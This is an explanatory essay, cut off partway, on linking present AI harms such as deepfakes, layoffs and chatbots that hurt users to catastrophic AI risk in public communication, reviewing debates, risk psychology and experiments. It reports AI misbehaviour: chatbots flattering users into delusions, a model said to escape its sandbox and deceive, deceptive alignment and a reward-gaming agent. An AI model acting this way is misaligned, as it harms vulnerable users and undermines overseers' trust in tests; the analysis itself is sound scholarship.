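# Linking present-day AI harms to catastrophic AI risk in public communication

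## What it means to link a present harm to a catastrophe

Public communication about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both harms that AI systems already cause, such as fake pornographic images of real people, and catastrophes that have not happened, in which AI kills people on a vast scale or humans permanently lose control of it. Campaigners, researchers, journalists and company executives discuss both. Many of those who fear a catastrophe begin with present harms, hoping to make the larger danger feel near. Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI hurts now. Others worry that linking the two makes a serious warning sound like hype. Both objections are claims about how audiences respond, and social scientists and polling firms have started to test them.

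### The terms

A present-day harm is damage that AI is already doing or clearly beginning to do, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), biased decisions, lost jobs, and chatbots that hurt their users. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 TIME article by Brauner and Chan, describes how the Dutch tax authority relied on AI-built risk profiles when it falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The demands for repayment pushed the families into poverty.

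Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future. A pandemic that terrorists designed with an AI's help, and that killed fifty million people, would be a catastrophe but would not cause extinction. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses "existential" and "catastrophic" almost interchangeably, whereas *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested Americans' responses to separate messages about weapons of mass destruction and about existential risk. A catastrophe differs from a present-day harm in size and need not be far off in time, although people on both sides of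 the argument sometimes call it "long-term".

Psychological distance is how far off a risk feels. The idea comes from *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010), which describes four ways something can be distant from a person's here and now: in time, in space, socially (does it happen to people like me, or to strangers?) and in how hypothetical it is. For most people, extinction caused by AI is remote on nearly all of these, since it has no date, place or known victim and experts disagree about how likely it is. By contrast, a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot happened at a particular time and place, to someone with a family. The theory also holds that distance makes people think more abstractly, but the evidence for this is now much weaker. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues,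 2025) tested the claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and found that distance in time shifted thinking by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. The four dimensions are still useful for describing why one risk feels closer than another.

A linking message presents a current harm as connected to a catastrophic risk. For example, a parent at a school meeting might say, "Nobody managed to stop those fake photos of our kids last spring, so who is going to stop the really powerful systems?" A leaflet that lists deepfakes on one line and human extinction on the next only puts the two side by side, and the reader has to supply the connection.

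### Four kinds of link

Speakers link present harms to catastrophic risk in at least four ways, and each requires the listener to believe something different. The differences are easiest to see when all four are applied to the same harm, here a chatbot that encouraged a user to hurt himself. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind, the suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, and the lawsuit that followed.

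The loosest way to link the two risks is to place them side by side, as in "A chatbot encouraged a user to hurt himself, and many AI scientists also warn that future systems could threaten human survival." The sentence doesn't connect its two halves, so strictly speaking it isn't a linking message. It is listed here mainly because so much real communication takes this form. The listener has to find both halves credible, and the first doesn't make the second easier to believe.

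A speaker can instead claim that the present harm and the catastrophe would share a cause, as in "Engineers who cannot stop a chatbot from encouraging a user to hurt himself will not be able to control a far more powerful system either." Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published a passage that moves from a chatbot telling a 14-year-old to kill himself to the question of what hope anyone has of controlling more advanced AI. The shared cause may also be the companies, as in "The firms that hurried out a chatbot that encouraged self-harm are now racing to build machines smarter than people." Brauner and Chan use both versions. They trace many harms to developers not knowing how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. Their example is a health system's algorithm that was meant to allocate care by need but used past spending as a stand-in, and so discriminated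 against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. They also blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and cite Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users.

A present harm can support one version of the link and not the other. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the intrusion of chatbots into the lives of vulnerable people as manipulative when companies optimise the products for engagement. If a chatbot kept a distressed user talking because of that optimisation, the harm came from a commercial choice that worked as designed. It would be good evidence of what the companies will do under pressure, but poor evidence that engineers cannot control their models. A speaker who uses the incident to argue that "we can't control it" is therefore making a technical claim about that incident, which an informed critic can check.

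Using an incident as a small-scale precedent goes a step further, since it treats the harm as an early instance of the catastrophe itself. A communicator might say, "A chatbot that encouraged a user to hurt himself, against its makers' own rules, is a small version of what losing control of AI would look like." This claim depends on how closely the incident resembles the catastrophe. In the chatbot case, a machine acted against a person's interests and a company failed to step in, but no system evaded its overseers or sought power, which is what most people who fear loss of control have in mind. Other incidents fit better. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the research firm Engagious, describes a script about an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. The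 firm calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Engagious tested the script in the summer of 2026 with focus groups whose members turned a dial to show their reactions moment by moment.

The last kind of link proposes one policy for both risks. A speaker might say, "A law that made companies let outsiders test their models, and report it when someone gets hurt, would protect chatbot users today and help catch a dangerous system later." Brauner and Chan propose several such measures, including independent audits of AI laboratories and public oversight of the computing power and data that go into large models. The main appeal of this link is that a listener can accept it without thinking extinction is at all likely. It fails when the two risks need different remedies. For example, age checks on companion chatbots do little to prevent a loss of control over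 AI, and export controls on advanced chips don't help a lonely fourteen-year-old who uses those chatbots. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

Real messages mix these kinds of link. The storyline that Engagious recommends starts with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, moves to the Hugging Face incident, then to future catastrophes, and ends with government measures such as incident reporting and a "kill switch". It sets risks side by side, offers a precedent and proposes policy. If such a script works, we can't tell from its success alone which links made it effective.

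### The dispute of 2023

The dispute that set present AI harms against catastrophic risk is now in the past, and its main texts are more than three years old. In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others called for a temporary halt to AI development. That spring, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had worked at Google, began to warn of its dangers. On 15 May, two weeks before the text that made the dispute famous, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that readers should notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to present problems.

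On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms people already felt, and a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) referred to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks". But the sentence itself named no present-day harm, and it was short enough to quote without the preamble.

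In June, *Nature* replied with an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It likened extinction talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. In August, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a longer case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, and charged that corporate laboratories produce reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Part of their argument rested on the premise that language models, which they compared to enormous Magic 8 Balls,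 cannot reason. Progress since then has made that premise outdated, but their complaint about where regulators look does not depend on it.

Two different replies followed. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued that people can care about both. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) disagreed with *Nature* over a principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before one may safely ignore it. Price added that governance has to deal with both kinds of risk, so attending to only one would hamper it. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, went further and called the choice between the concerns a false dichotomy, because the harms have common causes. Price's position requires only that attention to one risk need not detract from the other, while Brauner and Chan's also requires that the harms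 do share causes.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) restates the charge that speculative dangers draw scarce talent, money and attention and delay justice for marginalised people, but then argues that AI safety and AI ethics complement each other. In May 2026, Bender was still telling the BBC that AI companies' warnings are part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

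Among researchers, though, open conflict is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies present harms and injustice, and AI safety, which mostly anticipates the dangers of more capable systems. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other side while keeping to their own agenda, 59 tried to build on shared problems, and 32 attacked the other side. The 95.4 percent figure may be less bad than it sounds, since a technical paper on one narrow method has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field. Still, most researchers work without mentioning the other field, so the loud public argument of 2023 is a poor guide to what they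 do.

### Two questions and four outcomes

The participants in 2023 argued about audiences with little evidence of how audiences behave. Experiments and polls still had to test whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, and whether starting from present harms makes people more or less likely to support policy on catastrophic risk.

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of catastrophe lowers concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, found no consistent support for it in three experiments. But they studied the concerns of ordinary people who read headlines, while Hanna and Bender's complaint was mostly about regulators. Legislatures have limited hours for hearings and ministries have limited budgets, so officials could neglect present harms even if voters were as worried about them as before.

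Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about present harms, such as those affecting jobs and children, can make AI a more pressing political issue and so create demand for structural measures against its risks, including the most serious ones. That requires carry-over, meaning that a message about one AI risk raises concern or policy support on another. Carry-over might not happen, because people may respond to a story about a chatbot by wanting only safer chatbots, or may be put off when the story turns to extinction.

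Studies of these questions measure four different outcomes:

- Concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how far AI is capable of causing such harms, how likely they are within ten years and how large their impact would be.
- Concern about catastrophe, which the same questions can capture when they describe extinction or loss of control.
- Willingness to act, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would move people to do these things, and had respondents pick the most and least compelling from small sets. The result is a ranking of messages, with no count of petitions signed.
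- Support for policies aimed at catastrophic risk, such as government testing of powerful models.

A message can win support for a policy without convincing its audience of the danger. In Engagious's first round of groups, participants backed six policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Making a risk feel closer does not guarantee a change in attitudes either. In the two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), long-term policy risks felt closer to people who explored them through personalised AI simulations than to people who read an expert's account, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but the effect on attitudes was less consistent.

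## Why a link might raise concern, and why it might not

Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could help a linking message raise concern, and several that could make it fail. Almost all of them come from research on other subjects, such as memory, advertising and climate change. Researchers have tested two directly on AI: whether naming a nearer date makes a risk more worrying, and whether worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another. Any AI evidence for the rest is indirect. A harm can also frighten people without being good evidence that something worse is coming.

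### Mechanisms that would raise concern

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Vivid, much-reported events therefore seem more common than they are. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the idea to the death of Adam Raine, which they think leads people to see such outcomes as more common than they may be. They also point to searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety later that year, then rose when stories of AI-related suicides filled the press in late August 2025. The timing fits their account, but search volume doesn't show what people hoped to find.

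The availability heuristic gives only limited reason to expect a linking message to raise concern about catastrophic risk. Remembering a suicide linked to a chatbot should make such suicides seem more likely. It should make a loss of control over AI seem more likely only if the listener sees the suicide as an example of that, and the speaker has to explain why they should. Personal experience may also reduce concern. *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (Weber, 2006), a paper on why global warming did not yet scare people, argued that recent personal experience strongly influences how people evaluate risks. Most people's own experience of chatbots is probably of getting help with everyday tasks such as emails and recipes.

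Rogers and colleagues showed in 1977 that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is known as the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why talk of swarms of nanomachines fails to move audiences, while the death of a child affects any parent. They also use it to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* shifted American opinion on nuclear war even though nobody had lived through one. They argue that pictures of Hiroshima and memories of the Second World War gave viewers something personal to connect to the film. If this is right, linking present-day AI harms to catastrophic risk should work best on listeners who can picture the present-day harm happening to themselves or their family. But the original experiments measured recall. The memory research doesn't by itself show that relating information to oneself increases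 worry, or that worry about one's own child extends to worry about humanity.

*The As-If Machine* comes closer to testing personal relevance, although neither of its two experiments concerned AI risk. Participants wrote stories about themselves with suggestions from an AI. In one experiment, they imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Both exercises made the risk feel closer, but the satellite exercise shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's story, and the science-funding exercise by only 0.16. In both, people who knew little about the topic tended to shift more. That would favour personal messages about AI catastrophe, which many people have never thought about in detail. But a linking message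 makes a nearby harm personal and relies on that feeling extending to a more distant one, whereas these participants imagined the distant risk itself.

Psychological distance theory similarly predicts that a harm with a date, a place and a victim will make a remote catastrophe feel closer. *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested the effect of the date for AI. In March 2024, the researchers told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. Nearer dates generally did not produce more worry about job loss than distant ones, or more support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, though the three dated warnings together slightly raised concern about unemployment.

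The result is evidence against a campaign whose whole message is "soon". It is weaker evidence against a campaign that starts from a harm that has already happened, because a real victim makes the risk seem less hypothetical as well as closer. The result also concerned jobs, and people may think about the timing of unemployment quite differently from the timing of a disaster.

Worry may also spread from one risk to another by itself. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimate how often various dangers kill. Their estimates rose for all the dangers, including those unrelated to the story. Psychologists now call this affect generalization, meaning that a bad mood about one thing colours judgments of others. If it explains the response to AI messages, an upsetting story about a chatbot would raise fear of extinction even if the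 speaker never argued for a connection, and it would also raise fear of unrelated dangers such as house fires. To show that the argument in a linking message matters, an experimenter would therefore need a comparison group that heard the same story without the link.

### Mechanisms that would lower it

Other psychologists expect a new fear to displace an old one instead of spreading to it, because people can only worry so much. This idea of a "finite pool of worry" goes back to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who proposed in 1991 that people have limited resources for absorbing losses. Weber applied it to climate change. Weber thought that people take precautions only when they worry, but also warned campaigners to take care when raising concern about global warming, because they might lower concern about other risks. Applied to AI, the idea predicts that talk of extinction would reduce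 concern about deepfakes, as the distraction hypothesis holds, and that a message that opens with deepfakes could just as well reduce concern about extinction.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a natural experiment, because a large new worry arrived suddenly in many countries. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, studied worry and attention separately. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention for threats, but found limited evidence of a finite pool of worry. Worry about the pandemic and worry about climate change tended to rise together, and the belief that the two were connected did not fully explain this. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and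 found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies that point both ways. During the pandemic, climate concern fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. The paper also describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans who read a climate message that also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than those who read about the climate alone. A speaker who mentions deepfakes alongside extinction is doing something similar, and might lose support for action on both. But the result may not carry over, because two AI risks share a technology, while war and climate change have different causes and remedies. Ekinci and Van Lange, who tested the finite pool against affect generalization, found no fall in environmentally friendly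 behaviour among Britons exposed to the threat of COVID-19, and in some cases found more of it among those who felt closest to the pandemic.

In their study of AI, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction effect, but they measured worry, not attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to research money, expertise and regulators' time.

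Talk of death is a further obstacle. Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues set out in 1986, holds that reminders of mortality provoke anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and minimising or rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch the public's attention, but that people will then dismiss it. If they are right, a message linking present harms to catastrophic risk would lose its audience when it turned to extinction.

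The theory fits their evidence poorly, because a teenager's suicide is also a reminder of death, and by their account that story drew extraordinary public interest. Something other than mortality must explain the difference, perhaps that listeners can picture a teenager's death but not human extinction. An event at Harvard University also suggests that audiences will sometimes listen to direct talk of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI that nobody reins in rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject shifted most. But these people had chosen to attend and already thought the risk was high, and there was no comparison group, so the result doesn't show how a passer-by would react to a poster.

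*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives an economic reason for inaction that doesn't depend on fear. In its model, people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, who will enjoy later benefits, but extinction would kill the children too. A higher risk of extinction therefore raises people's discount rate, meaning they value future benefits less relative to present ones, and gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction. If this holds outside the model, a campaign could raise concern about extinction and still reduce willingness to act. The argument is strongest when the benefits of prevention come only in the distant future. It is weaker for people who expect an AI catastrophe within ten years, because they have plenty of selfish reasons to prevent it.

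Distrust is the mechanism with the least direct evidence. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, in which people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. Once they recognise a tactic, they judge the persuader's motives as well as the message. The prediction for AI is that listeners moved by a story about a child will feel used if they then notice that the speaker was leading up to human extinction. Critics who accuse AI companies of hype have already given the public a motive to suspect. The prediction is extrapolated from research on consumers, and the nearest AI finding concerns credibility. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people may have found it more believable than a claim of imminent disruption, according to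 UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

Trippenbach and colleagues add another barrier, which is that people underestimate exponential growth. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this bias in 1975, and even educated people who know about it show it. It matters most for speakers who present an incident as a small-scale precedent. Someone with this bias who hears that a chatbot harmed one user may expect only a few more harmed users over the next few years, so the example can lead them to underestimate the danger.

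### When a harm is evidence of something larger

None of these mechanisms depends on whether a present harm really points to a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, offers a way to ask. Its odds form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose Maria gives a 10% chance to a "dangerous world", in which advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless people change course, and a 90% chance to a safe one. Her odds of a dangerous world are 1 to 9. If she then reads about a harm that was equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and her odds don't change, so she should still say 10%, however much the story upset her. If the harm was twice as likely in dangerous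 worlds, her odds become 2 to 9, which is 2 chances in 11, or about 18%. If it was ten times as likely, they become 10 to 9, or about 53%.

So how horrifying a harm is doesn't directly affect its value as evidence. Repetition also matters less than it seems. A second, independent harm with a ratio of 2 would raise Maria's odds to 4 to 9, about 31%, but fifty newspaper stories about a single faulty product are only one piece of evidence. If seeing a harm should raise her estimate, then looking for it and not finding it should lower the estimate, at least a little.

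This reasoning is weak where it depends on numerical estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from records of many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither such records nor known rules, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a harm counts as evidence, have the same problem. Still, people can often agree that one harm is better evidence than another without agreeing on the ratio for either, and that is enough for a communicator to choose an example.

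Incidents matter even on Narayanan and Kapoor's own view. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, and they explain the term with an asteroid. When astronomers gave the asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, the true chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurement settled it. By contrast, no amount of observation today can reveal whether nuclear war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid, so by their account research and observation can help show whether the true risk is zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that one can mark off such a category of risk and then give it low priority, but both sides have reason to care what present-day systems do.

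### Harms as causes

A harm can help cause a catastrophe without being evidence of one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's potential, typically because a superintelligent system pursues goals that conflict with human survival. Accumulative risk is the chance that many smaller disruptions build up, interact and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

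She illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040, after several problems have built up that would not have been fatal alone. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, criminals break into homes through smart appliances, and governments watch everyone. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of all wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and because nobody believes official information, governments can't restore order or work together. Regional conflicts become larger wars.

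What a linking message may claim depends on which view it relies on. On the decisive view, a deepfake matters only as evidence about the kind of world we live in. On the accumulative view, it adds to the danger directly, and its importance depends on whether the damage persists and whether it weakens the institutions that would handle a crisis. A speaker who relies on the accumulative view has to argue that society could collapse permanently, but not that machines will seize power.

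Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the idea. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But although the pandemic disrupted every economy, most recovered, so it is not an obvious example of irreversible collapse. The second objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms will interact. She replies that this complexity is realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds. Until someone finds them, the scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Its trigger is also an attack on three continents' power supplies, which would be a disaster in any society, and it is unclear from the scenario how much the deepfakes and lost jobs contributed.

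Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about lost trust, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and they rank these above takeover if AI develops as they expect. However, they attribute such harms mainly to people and companies using AI for their own ends, giving attackers a smaller role than Kasirzadeh does, and they think the harms are unlikely to be existential. They also warn that a policy meant to reduce one risk can worsen the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which makes the slower harms worse. Releasing models openly would spread power, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A speaker who cites inequality to argue for licensing only a handful of laboratories may therefore be proposing a policy that increases inequality. Kasirzadeh is more hopeful,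 and proposes central oversight for the most advanced systems alongside a distributed network of monitors for everything else. Some measures avoid the conflict, such as the early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory reports of harmful incidents that Narayanan and Kapoor favour however AI develops.

### Deepfakes and lost jobs

A deepfake generator that produces a fake nude photograph is doing what its user asked. We should expect people to abuse such tools whether or not future systems will escape human control, so deepfakes are almost no evidence for or against that danger. Kasirzadeh makes the better argument for linking them to catastrophe, which is that fakes destroy the shared trust a society needs in an emergency. The shared-cause argument also applies, because companies and regulators failed to stop the fakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of social media gives this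 argument some support. They think companies gave safety too little weight, competition made this worse, and regulators acted slowly.

Fakery and propaganda are old problems that societies have survived, which counts against both arguments. A listener can also want the harm fixed for its own sake. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or labour displacement. Someone can therefore support a strict law on deepfakes while thinking AI catastrophe far-fetched, and a campaign that insists on linking the two may put that person off.

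One reason to link job loss to catastrophe is capability. A system that can do a whole job without help, including planning and correcting its own mistakes, is closer to the kind of system people fear than one that only finishes sentences. Another is that mass unemployment could weaken the tax base, the political order and people's bargaining power, which is the accumulative route described earlier. The objection is that machines have displaced workers since the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation, inequality and new political movements but not extinction. One would expect a wave of layoffs from either an ordinary, useful technology or a dangerous one.

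Low unemployment also offers no reassurance about AI misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but feared its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They point out that employers adopt AI slowly because they must buy products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, and an attacker has to do none of this. A campaign that treated job losses as the main sign of danger would therefore have trouble explaining itself if employment held up while attacks got worse. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the broader inference that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, calling it a non sequitur since the effects may be gradual only at first.

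### Chatbots that hurt their users

The most careful attempt to use a chatbot harm as evidence of catastrophic risk comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their online supplement *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025) collects press reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. A mechanic who had wanted help with troubleshooting came to believe, at ChatGPT's suggestion, that he had brought it to life and was fighting in a war between darkness and light. A woman who had managed her schizophrenia for years stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT convinced her that the diagnosis was wrong.

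Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on two facts, not on a claim that small harms now mean large harms later, and they note that chatbots also do a great deal of good. The first fact is that chatbots can explain that one should not flatter a person who is losing touch with reality, and then flatter that person anyway. The second is that the behaviour continued while companies tried to stop it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their anger and doubts. Within three days the company was changing the model's hidden instructions to forbid flattery. It later reported that new training had cut flattering replies in its own tests from 14.5% to under 6%, yet in July a writer could still lead chatbots into feeding delusions. The problem affected more than one product. Allan Brooks escaped a delusion partly because a second chatbot told him that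 the first one's claims were baseless, but when New York Times journalists tested the second chatbot, it fell into the same pattern.

To explain why this matters, they describe a man named John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful but does it to his friends anyway. They argue that we would not give John great power, even if his friends were vulnerable before he met them and even if he is kind to most people. In Bayesian terms, the evidence is that a sustained effort to prevent the harm failed, which should be more common if developers cannot give AI systems the goals they want than if they can.

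The first objection is about cause. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people mad or only attract the attention of people who were already ill. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, says that such cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems. He says they also occur in people without such problems, typically after many hours of use. The story of John is a fair reply on the technical argument, because flattering a sick person is a failure whether or not it made him sick. But a campaigner who tells an audience that a chatbot drove a healthy man insane is making a claim about cause, which needs medical evidence.

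Yudkowsky and Soares expect the companies to suppress the visible symptom eventually, and say that a patch would leave the underlying problem untouched. But if failure to fix the behaviour raises the odds of danger, a lasting fix has to lower them. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently argue that it lowers them only slightly, because companies would manage to hide the symptom whether or not the danger is real, but not that it leaves them unchanged. The technical reading of these cases is also weaker to the extent that companies optimised chatbots to keep people talking.

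Narayanan and Kapoor separate everyday misalignment, such as a chatbot's toxic replies, from the catastrophic kind. They argue that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones, and that one that misbehaves will be shut down and redesigned. Their example is a robot that is sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws on the way. The chatbot cases only partly fit this argument. Critics noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI responded, but many people were already using the product and the remedy was incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that society corrects a dangerous product quickly when injuries are easy to trace to their source, as with cars, and slowly when they aren't, as with social media. Delusions that develop over weeks of private conversation look more like the social media case.

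### Models that act against instructions

When a model deceives its testers or breaks out of a restricted environment, as an OpenAI model did in 2026, the incident resembles the feared catastrophe more closely than the other harms do. It is also the most likely to have a likelihood ratio well above 1, because models should rarely work around their supervisors if developers know how to make AI do what they intend. Deepfakes, layoffs and flattery would all occur even if AI were an ordinary commercial technology with careless owners.

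The main disagreement is over how rare such misbehavior is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an important, ordinary engineering problem that developers should check for before release and throughout use. They argue that defenders can examine the inside of the system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and protect targets such as power grids and banks so that a misbehaving model does limited damage. They also describe an AI agent that learned to drive a racing boat in endless circles because hitting the same targets earned more points than finishing the course. They think such an agent would be more useless than dangerous in the real world. If they are right, a working safety process should find disobedience during testing, just as crash tests produce wrecked cars. The AI Futures Project denies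 that this kind of control is enough when the system doesn't share its makers' aims.

The disagreement affects how strongly a good test result suggests that a model is safe. Those who fear deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, expect a dangerous model to pass its tests. They see a clean record as weak evidence of safety because a patient, deceitful model would have one too. The same reasoning limits what a speaker can conclude from a model that testers caught, since it was willing to evade control but lacked the skill or patience to get away with it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chatbots and delusions, saying that the models routinely push vulnerable users in a harmful direction but show no sign of a long-term strategy for doing so.

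## Experiments on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

The distraction hypothesis is a causal claim, so it is hard to test by following the news. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the argument as the claim that talk of existential risk has effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, that distract from real harms. The paper doubts both steps. It suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom, that ChatGPT attracted the money and worry about extinction followed. It adds that even if the talk did increase the hype, more hype would not necessarily mean less effort on present harms.

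An experiment can show whether extinction warnings change people's concern about present harms, because researchers decide at random who hears the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024 and published them in PNAS in April 2025. Their results apply to individual readers, not to editors, funders or lawmakers.

### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

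Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about harms that AI causes now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant between news outlets would not affect the answers. This made the headlines less realistic. The *Nature* editorial that Price answers objected to "fearmongering narratives", and the sober style may have removed some of that fearmongering.

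Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. A factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together, showed that people treated existential and immediate risks as separate. If the answers had reflected only one general feeling about AI, the experiments could not have tested whether concern about one kind of risk displaces concern about the other.

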